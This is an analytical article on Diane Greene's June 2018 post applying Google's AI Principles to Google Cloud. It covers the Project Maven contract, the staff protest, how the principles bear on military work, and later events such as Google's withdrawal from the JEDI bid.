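# Diane Greene's June 2018 Post Applying Google's AI Principles to Google Cloud

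## September 2017 to 1 June 2018: the Maven contract and the staff protest

*Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) is a blog post of about 400 words by Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business. In it, she told customers on 7 June 2018 that Google would not support AI for weaponized systems and would seek no further contracts under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. People still discuss the post because Google has since signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon and, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, its employees appear to have little leverage this time.

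### Greene's push for government customers

Google Cloud sells computing, data and AI services to organisations. When Greene ran it, Amazon and Microsoft dominated sales of these services to the US government, and Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) described the Maven contract as part of her major push to break into that market. Google had until then avoided most military work. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) recalled that after Google bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2013, it said it would honour the firm's existing military contracts but pursue no new ones for it. Greene ended up with much the same arrangement for Maven.

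In August 2017 James Mattis, the defense secretary, spent half a day with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and also met representatives of Amazon. Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018) cites anonymous officials who recalled that Mattis began the trip with deep reservations about moving the military's data to a commercial cloud and returned convinced that much of it had to move. In September the Pentagon announced the plan that became JEDI, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google's Maven deal dates from the same month.

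### What Maven did and what Google supplied

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, created Maven on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2017). Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, so the team's first task was to automate part of the viewing for the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team was to label footage, develop or buy computer-vision algorithms, and fit them into existing military programmes in 90-day sprints. If that went well, Work wanted similar technology in other areas of defense intelligence.

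The software scanned drone footage for as many as 38 categories of object, such as cars, buildings and people, and flagged what it found for a human analyst to examine. Drew Cukor, the Marine Corps colonel in charge of the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Both the executives who later defended Google's part in Maven and the staff who opposed it could have quoted Cukor. He said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", but also that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

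Google joined Maven as a subcontractor through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia, and Google's name did not appear publicly. When the deal became public in March 2018, a Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron, for *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, that the company was providing "open source TensorFlow APIs" for recognising objects in unclassified data. TensorFlow is Google's free machine-learning library, and the APIs are the interfaces programmers use to work with it. In April the company added that any Google Cloud customer could get the same object-recognition software. By Google's account, then, Maven was buying a general-purpose service.

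Google's internal records suggest its work was closer to custom development. According to a project timeline obtained for The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, met 50 members of the Google team in October 2017. A week later, Google staff travelled to Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the analysts who would use the product. Engineers kept improving the product with the military, including its user interface. They had begun with "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking" of certain objects and were considering harder uses that the customer had asked about. The digital-rights group EFF had already inferred from a protest letter by Google employees that the company was providing engineers as well as software. Engineers can build a custom system from free code,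 so the two descriptions are compatible, but Google's statements to the press in March and April mentioned only the code.

### What the deal was worth

After the news broke, Greene told a company town hall that the contract was for "only" $9 million. Aileen Black, who worked on Google's defense sales team, had given colleagues larger numbers in September 2017, in emails that The Intercept published on 31 May 2018. "Total deal $25-$30M, $15M to Google over the next 18 months," she wrote. She added, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." Google Cloud spokesperson Jane Hynes declined to discuss the emails, leaving the difference between $9 million and $15 million unexplained.

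The press read the $250 million as revenue that Google expected for itself. The Intercept did so when it broke the story, and The Intercept (2019) again wrote of a potential "$250 million annual contract". But Black's sentence is about spending on the programme, so the figure may be the budget for the whole programme, which would pay every contractor. The same email chain contains a remark that Amazon's cloud arm "has some work loads" connected with Maven. As evidence of growth, The Intercept cited the extra $100 million that the Pentagon allocated to Maven a month after the contract became public. That money was for Maven as a whole, which if anything favours reading the $250 million as a programme budget too. Black was telling colleagues about a deal that Google had just won, so she presumably hoped that the company would get a good part of the later spending, but she did not write how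 large a part.

The sales team valued the deal for the government work it might lead to. Black called Maven "directly related" to a memo she had sent about moving the Defense Department to the cloud, apparently a reference to JEDI. She also said the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" the security certification that Google Cloud needed for government work, which she called "priceless". *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals* (Bergen, 2018) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the deal was small but cloud executives saw it as leverage for bigger defense contracts.

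In the emails, Google employees also argued about secrecy. Fei-Fei Li, head scientist at Google Cloud, warned that the contract was "red meat to the media" and urged colleagues to protect the positive image they had built around "Democratizing AI". Black had secured an agreement that neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. She still expected that Google's involvement "will eventually get out" and asked whether it would be better to release the news on the company's own terms, but Google made no announcement.

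### The protest

Staff learned of the project in late February 2018, when information about it circulated on an internal mailing list, and on 6 March Conger and Cameron broke the story in the technology publication Gizmodo. Some employees were outraged that Google would offer its resources for surveillance technology used in drone operations, while others argued that the project raised important ethical questions about machine learning. Also on 6 March, The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) revealed the arrangement with ECS Federal.

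Google's defence hardly changed over the next three months. In March the spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non ...". In April the company added that the work was meant to save lives and spare people tedious viewing. Greene assured employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons".

On 4 April an open letter from employees to Pichai became public, and Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprinted it in full. The letter opens with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war" and ends by demanding that Google cancel Maven immediately and draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The signers granted that Greene's assurances excluded "a narrow set of direct applications", but said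 Google was building the technology for a military customer that could easily use it for those applications after delivery. They were not persuaded by the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, because they believed Google's history and its direct reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart. They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

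Few of the critics accepted the company's description of the work as "non-offensive." Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) explained in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that some drones rely on this sort of image analysis to identify human targets for missile strikes. Software that only flags images can therefore be an early step towards a killing, even if a person takes every later step. Several people at Google, including AI engineers, dismissed the company's argument when they spoke to Bergen. Some employees, including the company's AI chief, Jeff Dean, supported selling the defense industry services such as Gmail but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons, while others wanted no military work at all.

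About 3,100 employees had signed by early April and nearly 4,000 by mid-May, when Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen were resigning. These were the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Those leaving objected to AI in drone warfare, and several also complained that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in workers' objections. Firstpost cited a person familiar with the deal as saying that by June more than 4,600 employees had signed and at least 13 had resigned.

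Academics joined the protest by signing the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, hosted by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). More than 700 had signed by 1 June and 1,179 by 25 June, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Terry Winograd. They went further than the staff had. They argued that Maven implicated Google in targeted killing, including strikes on people selected by probabilities drawn from surveillance footage rather than for anything they were known to have done, and that better image analysis could not fix the legal and moral problems with such strikes. They also predicted that commanders would be tempted to reduce or remove human review once they came to trust the algorithms. This prediction concerned later systems and did not contradict Google's description of the current one. Besides an end to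 the contract, the academics asked Google to renounce military technology, keep its users' personal data out of military operations and support a ban on autonomous weapons.

Gizmodo noted a weakness in the demand to cancel the contract. If Google was supplying only open-source software, the military could keep using it without Google's help. Withdrawal would deprive the Pentagon only of whatever work Google's engineers were adding themselves. The internal timeline suggests that they were adding such work, which supports the protesters' case.

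### From the April town hall to the meeting of 1 June

At a town hall on 11 April, Greene tried to settle the matter by announcing that Google was drafting ethical principles for the use of its technology. She said these would have to be in place before Google committed to any more work on Maven or similar projects. According to Defense One's sources, she also expressed regret that Google had signed the contract before it had such principles. She called Maven a "proof of concept" but did not explain what it was meant to prove. She also repeated that Google would not build weapons for the Pentagon, but did not define "weapons".

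Most of the audience appears to have been unimpressed. Several employees told Defense One that they were surprised to learn that Google might bid for JEDI, and they expected many colleagues to object to cloud services that supported combat operations even indirectly. A senior defense official called Maven a "pathfinder" for further collaboration and described the quarrel inside Google as "baggage" that made the company a less attractive partner. Greene and others later hosted several debates with speakers for and against the project. Employees had expected an update within weeks, but by the middle of May they were still waiting and the principles had not arrived. One employee told Gizmodo that the company should have dealt with the ethical concerns "before we entered this contract".

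At the end of May, Google told *The New York Times* that the coming principles would rule out using AI in weapons. On the morning of Friday 1 June, a day after The Intercept published the sales emails, Greene spoke at "Weather Report", the cloud division's weekly staff meeting. She said that the contract had always been for 18 months and would end in March 2019, and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". Google would keep working on the project until then, so the staff did not get the immediate cancellation they had asked for.

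Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduced an account of Greene's reasons that three people had given Gizmodo. She reportedly said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. As reported, her judgement was about harm to Google and left open whether the work itself had been wrong.

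Reports of the meeting conflict on whether she also ruled out other contracts of the same kind. That afternoon one of the protesters sent the petition's more than 4,000 signers a celebratory email, seen by Bergen, which said Greene had told staff that Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts". A person familiar with the discussion likewise told Wakabayashi and Shane that the company was backing away from its AI work with the military. But multiple people with knowledge of the decision told The Intercept (2018) that Google had made no commitment to forgo other military contracts involving AI. The protester had an interest in announcing a broad victory, and although Bloomberg quoted Greene directly on the end of Maven, no outlet quoted her directly on other contracts. Even if she said what the email reports, she may not have committed Google to much, because "similar" could cover all military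 AI or only the analysis of drone footage. She did not mention JEDI at the meeting. Staff would have to look for the limits on military work in the principles, which she said the company expected to announce the following week.

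## 7 June 2018: what Greene's post says

Pichai published the promised principles on Thursday 7 June 2018, and Greene posted her own text later that day. Unlike Pichai, she mentioned Maven, and she was writing for Google's customers. She hoped that "our customers and partners can understand and respect this decision", and she closed with Google Cloud's commitments to them, "including all of the government". She described Google's "extraordinary engineers and researchers" as excited about the impact of its products. She acknowledged "calls for Google to cancel" the Maven contract but did not mention that thousands of her colleagues had made them. Companies that ran on Google's servers might well have wondered that week whether a staff protest could cut off their service, and much of the post reads as an answer to that worry.

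### The post, paragraph by paragraph

Greene began by promising that Google, "including Google Cloud, will not support the use of AI for weaponized ...". She added that the company's leading AI researchers had helped guide the principles.

In her next paragraph, Greene assured readers that Google would "not pursue certain types of government contracts", which she did not list. She said it was still doing everything it could "within these guidelines" for the government, the military and veterans, and gave cybersecurity, productivity tools, healthcare and "other forms of cloud initiatives" as examples. She did not commit Google to a particular contract, but she let the Pentagon know that the company was still selling to it.

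"Productivity tools" could cover a lot. Defense One's *Here's How Google Pitched AI Tools to Special Operators Last Month* (2018) describes a document that Google's sales team handed out at a special operations conference in Tampa on 24 May, two weeks before Greene's post. The document promoted Google Cloud's machine learning for sifting captured documents, images, audio and video, and for gathering intelligence from open sources. It also offered to "tailor the proposed workflow to fit your mission", which ordinary buyers of a general-purpose service don't get. Software that helps an analyst search a seized laptop faster is plainly a productivity tool, and what the analyst finds may help someone pick the target of a drone strike. When Defense One asked whether Greene's phrase included such work, Google's spokespeople pointed to her post and declined to say more.

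In the third paragraph Greene defended Maven. She called it a "limited contract" involving drone footage and "low-res object identification using AI", and wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent". Her description of the work is incomplete because it covers only the object-identification algorithms. *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* quotes internal emails, reviewed by Gizmodo, in which a Google employee on the project wrote of a "Google-earth-like" system offering "an exquisite capability" for analysing drone footage in near real time. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Google Cloud started work on both the algorithms and what Cukor hoped would be "a kind of Google Earth for war", a map display with intelligence attached to coordinates.

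Her claim about intent is harder to dismiss, because Manson found that many of the military operators did want to save American lives and reduce harm to civilians. But C4ISRNET (2018), a trade publication on military technology, pointed out that better intelligence can save soldiers' lives either by warning a patrol of an ambush or by showing when an enemy camp has too few guards and is open to attack. Greene did not specify how lives would be saved. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes a remark from Manson's book by a Google engineer who had opposed the project and complained, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how."

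In a disclaimer in the fourth paragraph, Greene wrote that she expected the uses of Google's cloud and AI to be "overwhelmingly positive for the world", but that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology". This is true, especially of Maven. Google had built its Maven software on the free TensorFlow library, and C4ISRNET noted that this made it harder to put restrictions into the code and left the Pentagon free to keep refining the software. The Pentagon did so. According to Kraus, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended in 2019, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. But the disclaimer is a weaker excuse for software that engineers develop for one customer whose purposes they know than for a library that anyone can download.

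Greene then wrote that she wanted to be "unequivocal that Google Cloud honors its contracts", so Google would not cancel the Maven contract. She also promised, "We will not be pursuing follow on contracts for the Maven project." Until the contract ended, Google would meet its obligations "in a way that works long-term" for the customer and was "also consistent with our AI principles". The wording suggests a handover that would leave the Pentagon with something usable, and that is roughly what happened.

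### The principles Pichai published

The document that Google released under Pichai's name sets seven objectives for AI. It should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that accord with the other principles. Pichai called these "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", he then named four areas in which Google would not "design or deploy" AI:

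- technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm", although Google could proceed despite a material risk if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks";
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury;
- surveillance technology that breaks "internationally accepted norms";
- anything with a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

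C4ISRNET read the list as an absolute ban only on AI specifically intended for weapons. The other exclusions depend on how Google weighs the benefits, or on norms and legal principles that people interpret differently. In *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google's new principles*, written for Amnesty International, Abdul Rahim (2018) asked who would decide what counts as "widely accepted". An undated PDF of Google's *AI Principles* contains the additional sentence "this list may evolve", and Fortune (2025) found that the version Google issued in February 2025 no longer included the wording on weapons and surveillance.

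Pichai also said Google would continue its military work in cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Greene's examples overlap with his only on cybersecurity and healthcare. Pichai did not mention productivity tools or cloud initiatives, the two broadest items in her post. His inclusion of training is also problematic because, as a commentary republished by the think tank CNAS (2018) remarked with some sarcasm, military training has a good deal to do with injuring people.

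### "Weaponized systems" and "principal purpose"

Greene's sentence on weapons is broader than Pichai's rule, both in the activities it rules out and in the systems it covers. Pichai's "design or deploy" means building AI or putting it into service. Greene's "support" could also mean storing the data for it, running a customer's own software or giving technical help. A "weaponized system" is, on a plain reading, anything that carries a weapon. A Reaper drone can fire missiles, but C4ISRNET describes drones as intelligence and reconnaissance platforms "first and foremost". Software for a Reaper's camera is therefore AI for a weaponized system, even though the software's principal purpose is to observe.

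Suppose Google supplies a program that marks vehicles in drone video. An analyst checks the marks and passes on a location, and a commander orders a strike. Greene's sentence rules out supplying the program if the drone was armed, and arguably also if an unarmed drone was finding targets for an armed one. Google could defend itself under Pichai's rule by arguing that the program finds vehicles and does not "directly" facilitate the injury, because two people make decisions between the detection and the injury. A critic could point to the word "implementation" and argue that if the customer uses the program mainly to choose targets, its purpose in practice is to facilitate injury, whatever its designers intended. The critic would still have to show that the help is direct, and Pichai did not define "directly".

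Google could fairly argue that Pichai's wording was the rule and Greene's was a summary of it. She introduced her sentence with "we announced that" and judged the remaining Maven work against "our AI principles". Pichai also summarised the rule loosely, writing that "we are not developing AI for use in weapons" without mentioning a principal purpose. Customers and employees who took either summary literally would have expected Google to refuse more work than it had committed to refuse.

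### Would Maven have passed?

Judged by its official purpose, Maven does not fall under the weapons exclusion. In his founding memo for the U.S. Department of Defense, Work asked for "actionable intelligence and insights at speed" and did not mention strikes. In November 2019, Shanahan still denied that Maven was "a weapons project", according to FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*.

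But the memo also tied the work to the campaign against ISIS, in which the United States was bombing people, and Defense One reported in June 2018 that Google's work had already helped the Air Force target terrorists in the Middle East. Manson told The Verge, in *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), that she had asked someone for her book whether strikes were an intended part of the project. The person replied, "Yeah, of course," and said the goal of the intelligence was "to take out high-value targets". This is one unnamed person's recollection, but it fits the reporting from 2018 and Cukor's public remark about weapon systems. It is therefore hard to argue that Maven had nothing to do with injuring people, and Google's case under the weapons exclusion depends almost entirely on the word "directly".

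The surveillance exclusion is no clearer. Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who helped write the academics' letter against Maven, told Gizmodo that states dispute the norms on espionage and drone surveillance. He thought Maven raised issues that should have led Google to reject it, "depending on how one interprets this qualification". C4ISRNET judged that the long-term surveillance behind targeted killings in Afghanistan was probably out of bounds, while the same technology might be permissible over Iraq in the fight against ISIS. The software would be identical in both places, so Google could not settle the question by examining it. Kraus writes that Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan but does not say in which kinds of mission.

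Pichai gave four factors by which Google would evaluate likely uses of its technology. Most of them count against Maven.

| Factor | What Google considers | Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Primary purpose and use | How closely the technology relates to a harmful use, or how easily someone could adapt it to one | Unfavourable: the same detections can protect a patrol or guide an attack |
| Nature and uniqueness | Whether the technology is unique or generally available | Mixed: TensorFlow is free to all, but Google's engineers built further software on top of it |
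| Scale | Whether the use will have significant impact | Unfavourable: Work planned to extend the technology to other intelligence work, and Kraus counts over 60 sites using Maven in 2018 |
| Nature of Google's involvement | Whether Google provides general-purpose tools, integrates tools for a customer or develops custom solutions | Unfavourable: Hendrix's interview with Manson describes an interface and algorithms for one customer |

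Pichai did not say how much each factor weighs or how bad a result must be before Google refuses. A Google representative told The Verge for *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons* (2018) that the company would probably not have joined Maven if the principles had existed earlier. In The Verge's account, the application was "hypothetically permitted" because it was non-offensive, but too close for comfort. That reading of the principles seems right. Maven would probably have passed the list of exclusions and been rejected on judgement, so managers with a different judgement could have accepted it under the same rules. Tracy Frey, a director at Google Cloud, later defended this reliance on judgement in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020), arguing that no checklist can sort acceptable from unacceptable work because the answer depends on how technology, data and use combine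 in each case.

Abdul Rahim argued that Google faced a dilemma. If Maven broke the principles on human rights grounds, Google had no excuse for not cancelling it immediately; if Maven complied, the principles had "fundamental loopholes". Greene's post commits Google to the view that it could finish the contract in compliance with the principles. The representative's remark may help explain this position, since a company can think a job permissible and still regret taking it. But that explanation also supports Abdul Rahim's point about loopholes, because it means the principles did not exclude the project that had prompted Google to write them.

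### When Google saw the need for principles

Greene wrote that Google "saw the need for a set of principles" when it first considered the contract. But according to Meyer, she expressed regret in April over signing it without such guidelines. This suggests that Google was catching up, rather than being careful from the beginning as her post can imply.

The dates are compatible with both. Frey writes that Google began developing the principles in mid-2017, after Maven began and before Google took the contract, so the company could have been considering the contract at the time. But Frey was writing three years later on behalf of the company, and she did not connect the start of drafting with Maven. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, described a different sequence in November 2019, saying that Google had decided to "press the reset button" on Maven until it could develop principles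 and review processes.

Most likely, some people at Google saw the need in 2017 and the company signed anyway. Greene's sentence would then be true, but the decision would look worse, because Google would have taken on the work knowing it had no rules for it. Greene regretted that part in April and left it out in June.

### What Greene left out

Greene called the contract "limited" but did not give its value or its end date, which she had told staff six days earlier. She did not explain who would decide whether a deal complied with the principles, whether anyone outside Google would check, or what would happen if a team broke them. Pichai did not explain this either. Google described its reviews only later.

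She also made no promise about contracts similar to Maven, although reports of the 1 June meeting had conflicted on the question and the post was an obvious place to settle it. She ruled out follow-on contracts "for the Maven project", so Google could have analysed drone video for another Pentagon programme without breaking that promise. Only the weapons sentence and the principles might have prevented such work, and Maven shows how uncertain it is that they would have.

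Two days before the post appeared, Asaro had also told Bergen that separating AI for the military from ordinary cloud services such as storage and email "gets tricky", because "a lot of those cloud services are tied to the AI that they're using". Greene's own sales staff often told customers that machine learning was part of the company's cloud services, including Gmail. A military unit that buys email or storage from Google may therefore be buying AI as well, even if the contract doesn't mention it.

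How serious this is depends on the service. Google was in the running for an $8 billion Pentagon contract for email and web documents, and few people would say that a spam filter supports a weapon. JEDI was harder to classify because the Pentagon had described its purpose as letting "warfighters" make decisions at "mission-speed", and a cloud that did this could store drone footage and run the software that searched it. Under Pichai's factors, such a sale looks fairly innocent because Google would be providing general-purpose tools. Greene's post can be read as allowing the sale, as one of the "other forms of cloud initiatives" that she said would continue, or as ruling it out, because it could support the use of AI for weaponized systems, which she said Google would not do.

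## June 2018 to 2024: how the post was received and whether Google kept to it

Greene's post drew far less comment than Pichai's principles, and the coverage focused mostly on what it meant for Maven. GeekWire quoted her line that "Google Cloud honors its contracts" and her description of the drone work, then turned to JEDI. It reasoned that Google "would now appear to be out of the running" if the Pentagon insisted on a single supplier for a cloud that would also serve troops in battle. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Google Says It Will Maintain Relationship With Military* led with Google's continued work on Maven. Greene had written the line about contracts to reassure customers, but anyone who had heard a week earlier that Google was leaving Maven could fairly read it as a partial retreat from that decision.

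Computerworld noticed that Greene's defence of Maven could also be used to argue for a new contract. If "saving lives was the overarching intent", similar work might qualify for Pichai's exception for technologies whose benefits outweigh their risks. But Pichai attached that exception only to the rule on overall harm, so a new contract would still have to comply with the rule on weapons.

### Reactions to the principles

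Campaigners against autonomous weapons were the most pleased with Pichai's document. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty banning such weapons, called it a "welcome commitment". Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, told Computerworld that Google had taken a "very specific, clear and forthright stand". Journalists were more critical. Kelleher (2018) titled his article *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, and GeekWire found some of the caveats "large enough to drive an autonomous tank through".

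The two groups were judging the document by different cases. Pichai's rule plainly covers a weapon that picks and attacks human targets by itself, but it may not cover Maven. Walsh was too generous even on autonomous weapons. Miles Brundage, then an AI policy researcher at Oxford, pointed out in Bloomberg's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* that Pichai had ruled out only "injury to people", so Google could still supply AI for cyberattacks or for autonomous weapons aimed at buildings. Castelino (2018) wrote in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, for the Arms Control Association, that it was unclear whether the principles would keep Google out of another programme like Maven, but counted the announcement as a win for supporters of a treaty.

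Several Google employees told Bloomberg that staff were lukewarm. One signer of the petition was glad that the company had finally addressed the issue but found the language on surveillance too cautious.

EFF called the principles "well thought-out and promising" and recommended that other companies consider similar ones. It worried most about enforcement, because Google had not committed to independent and transparent review and the public would have to trust secret internal processes. EFF also thought Google was sidestepping the harder questions by appealing to "widely accepted" law, because governments had not settled how international law applies to many uses of AI. It preferred that Google not build AI-assisted surveillance systems at all.

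The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 also welcomed the effort but criticized its vague terms. It said Google had not defined AI, explained how it would weigh harm to one group of users against benefit to another, or said what it would do about technologies with both civilian and military uses. ARTICLE 19 also raised a problem with the surveillance exclusion that clearer wording would not fix. Companies often collect data for an innocent purpose, and the police or intelligence agencies then compel them to hand it over.

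Six months later, Google answered the charge of vagueness by describing the principles as "intentionally high-level to allow flexibility as technology and circumstances evolve". That is a reasonable way to write rules for a fast-changing technology, but it also makes EFF's request more pressing, because more depends on the judgement of whoever interprets them.

Amnesty's Abdul Rahim wanted Google to cancel the Maven contract immediately, because "2019 is too long to wait". Greene's only answer was that Google honors its contracts. This is a good commercial reason, but it does not address Abdul Rahim's concern that Google might contribute to unlawful strikes during the contract's remaining nine months.

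### Robert Work and the "moral hazard"

Defence officials had the opposite complaint. Robert Work, who had founded Maven as deputy defense secretary, had since left the Pentagon and joined the advisory board of Govini, a data company. Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reported his remarks at a Washington conference on 26 June 2018. He said Google employees worried that the military might use their work to take lives, but asked "what if it saves American lives?" and suggested the number might be 500.

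Work accused the employees of creating "an enormous moral hazard for themselves". In economics, moral hazard means taking more risks because someone else will bear the consequences. Work seems to have meant that Google's staff could keep their consciences clear while soldiers faced the danger. He added that the Pentagon had picked Maven as the "least objectionable" way to try out AI. Three teams of seven people, working constantly, could get through only about 15 percent of the video. He also complained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official* that the employees "never talked to DOD, as I understand it".

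"I fully agree that it might wind up with us taking a shot," he conceded, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Defense Official ‘Alarmed’ About Google Retreat From AI Plan*. The protesters had been saying this since the spring, and Google's spokespeople had avoided the point by calling the work "non-offensive".

Several speakers responded later the same day. Heather Roff, an associate fellow at Cambridge University, objected to "lives saved" as a measure because it hides a technology's indirect effects. Her other reason was that a multinational company that helps the American defence industry may end up helping other countries too. Christina Monaco of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, asked how to count the lives saved by avoiding an action. Josh Marcuse, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, was closer to Work's view. He said that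 adversaries would use AI and that he did not want to arrive at "a smart battlefield with a dumb weapon". He also argued that the Pentagon needed the companies' help to use a dangerous technology safely.

Work's figure of 500 was hypothetical, and he did not estimate how many lives would depend on Google in particular. Marcuse made a better argument, which did not depend on the number of lives. He argued that if the military was going to adopt AI anyway, careful engineers might do more good inside the project than outside it. But this assumes that a supplier has some influence over how a customer uses its product, and Greene had just written that Google could not control all downstream uses.

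Work also asked why the same employees did not object to Google's AI research centre in China, where, he said, the military would use "anything that's going on in that center". This charge of inconsistency is somewhat persuasive, but it relies on the idea that Google is responsible for what an army later does with its research, which is what the protesters believed about Maven.

### Greene's defence of the principles

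Greene spoke about the controversy at a dinner in San Francisco in late June, according to Fortune's *Google's Diane Greene Says Tech Companies Need to Set Boundaries*. She said technology was moving "faster than the regulators can move". As an example, she described an airport where the authorities had threatened to take her camera if she took any pictures, and she had asked how they were going to get the pictures out of the cloud. She compared technology companies to governments writing constitutions, and said the companies had to discuss "the worst possible use of a technology" and decide whether it was acceptable.

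Greene's test is stricter than Pichai's, which depends on a technology's "principal purpose or implementation". The worst use of software that finds people in drone video is presumably to help kill the wrong ones, and a company that took her test seriously would have had to decide whether it could accept that risk before signing the contract. Google Cloud later took up her comparison and called the principles "a living constitution". The comparison is somewhat flattering to Google, which wrote and interpreted its own rules and could change them, whereas citizens can usually go to court or vote when a government ignores its constitution.

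### The reviews

In December 2018, Google explained who would decide whether a deal complied with the principles, which Greene had not done in her post. A "responsible innovation team", which included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers, assessed projects, products and deals first. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on the technology and its applications. The hardest cases, including any that affected several products, went to a council of senior executives.

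By then, Google had carried out more than 100 reviews, assessing the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes in each case. Most proposals complied with the principles. Google changed some of them, including research on visual speech recognition (software that reads lips). To make misuse of that research less likely, it set out the model's limits and its benefits for people who need assistance. Google also held back a few products, such as a general-purpose facial recognition service, which it would not offer until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions".

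Holding back facial recognition probably cost Google some sales, so the reviews were more than a formality. However, Google's account does little to show whether it kept to Greene's post, because all its examples were products or research. It did not disclose how many of the reviews concerned military customers, or whether it had turned any of those customers away. Google planned to add an external advisory group to "complement" its internal process, which was less than the independent review EFF had asked for.

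### JEDI

The clearest case of Google turning down military business after the post is JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon contract. On 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due, the company announced that it would not compete. In a statement printed in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said it "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract were beyond its current government certifications.

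Aileen Black, who had written the sales emails about Maven a year earlier, told Federal News Network (2018) that Google made the decision because the Pentagon wanted a single vendor, which could not pick only the jobs that suited its principles. If the Pentagon had allowed several vendors, she said, Google could have made "a very compelling" offer for portions of the work. She said the decision was unrelated to Maven. Certification was a more basic problem, because JEDI called for Level 6 of the Pentagon's cloud security requirements, which covers secret data, and apparently only Amazon had it. Microsoft had Level 5. Alfred Rivera, a former official at the Pentagon's IT agency, also cited Google's reluctance to build separate infrastructure for one customer or to let the Defense Department inspect its code.

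Google put the principles first in its statement, and headlines did the same, including Detrick (2018), *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*. But Google lacked a required certification, so it was unlikely to win. Three years later Thomas Kurian, Greene's successor, wrote that Google had not been "in a position to bid" because of the classification levels and other technical requirements, and mentioned the principles only after that. Most likely the principles gave Google a respectable reason to leave a competition it expected to lose. They may also have influenced the decision, because Black's point about a single vendor is sound and the company had recently faced a staff revolt. Detrick noted that critics also asked why the principles ruled out JEDI when Google was still working on Dragonfly, a version of its search engine that would comply with Chinese censorship.

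### Kent Walker's email

Google did let its Maven contract run out. In an early 2019 email obtained by The Intercept, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, repeated that the company would not renew its "image-recognition contract" with the Defense Department. He wrote that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work and use "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform" to support "some workloads". Walker specified that this meant the "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI or other Cloud Services".

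Walker wrote that Google had worked closely with the Pentagon on a transition "consistent with our AI Principles and contractual commitments", and that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. He did not say who would pay Google for the servers or which parts of Maven would run on them. When The Intercept asked, a spokesperson said he could only "reiterate what was mentioned".

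Greene had promised that Google would "not be pursuing follow on contracts for the Maven project". Google kept that promise on a literal reading. Another company held the new contract, and Google was selling that company a general-purpose service that anyone with a credit card could buy.

The case against Google is that a follow-on contract continues the work, and Google would now earn money from that work through an intermediary. Google had first joined Maven in much the same way, as a subcontractor to ECS Federal. It also could not rely on Greene's disclaimer about downstream uses. A company that sells computing power to millions of customers cannot know what each of them does with it, but Google knew this project, helped arrange the transition and approved the buyer.

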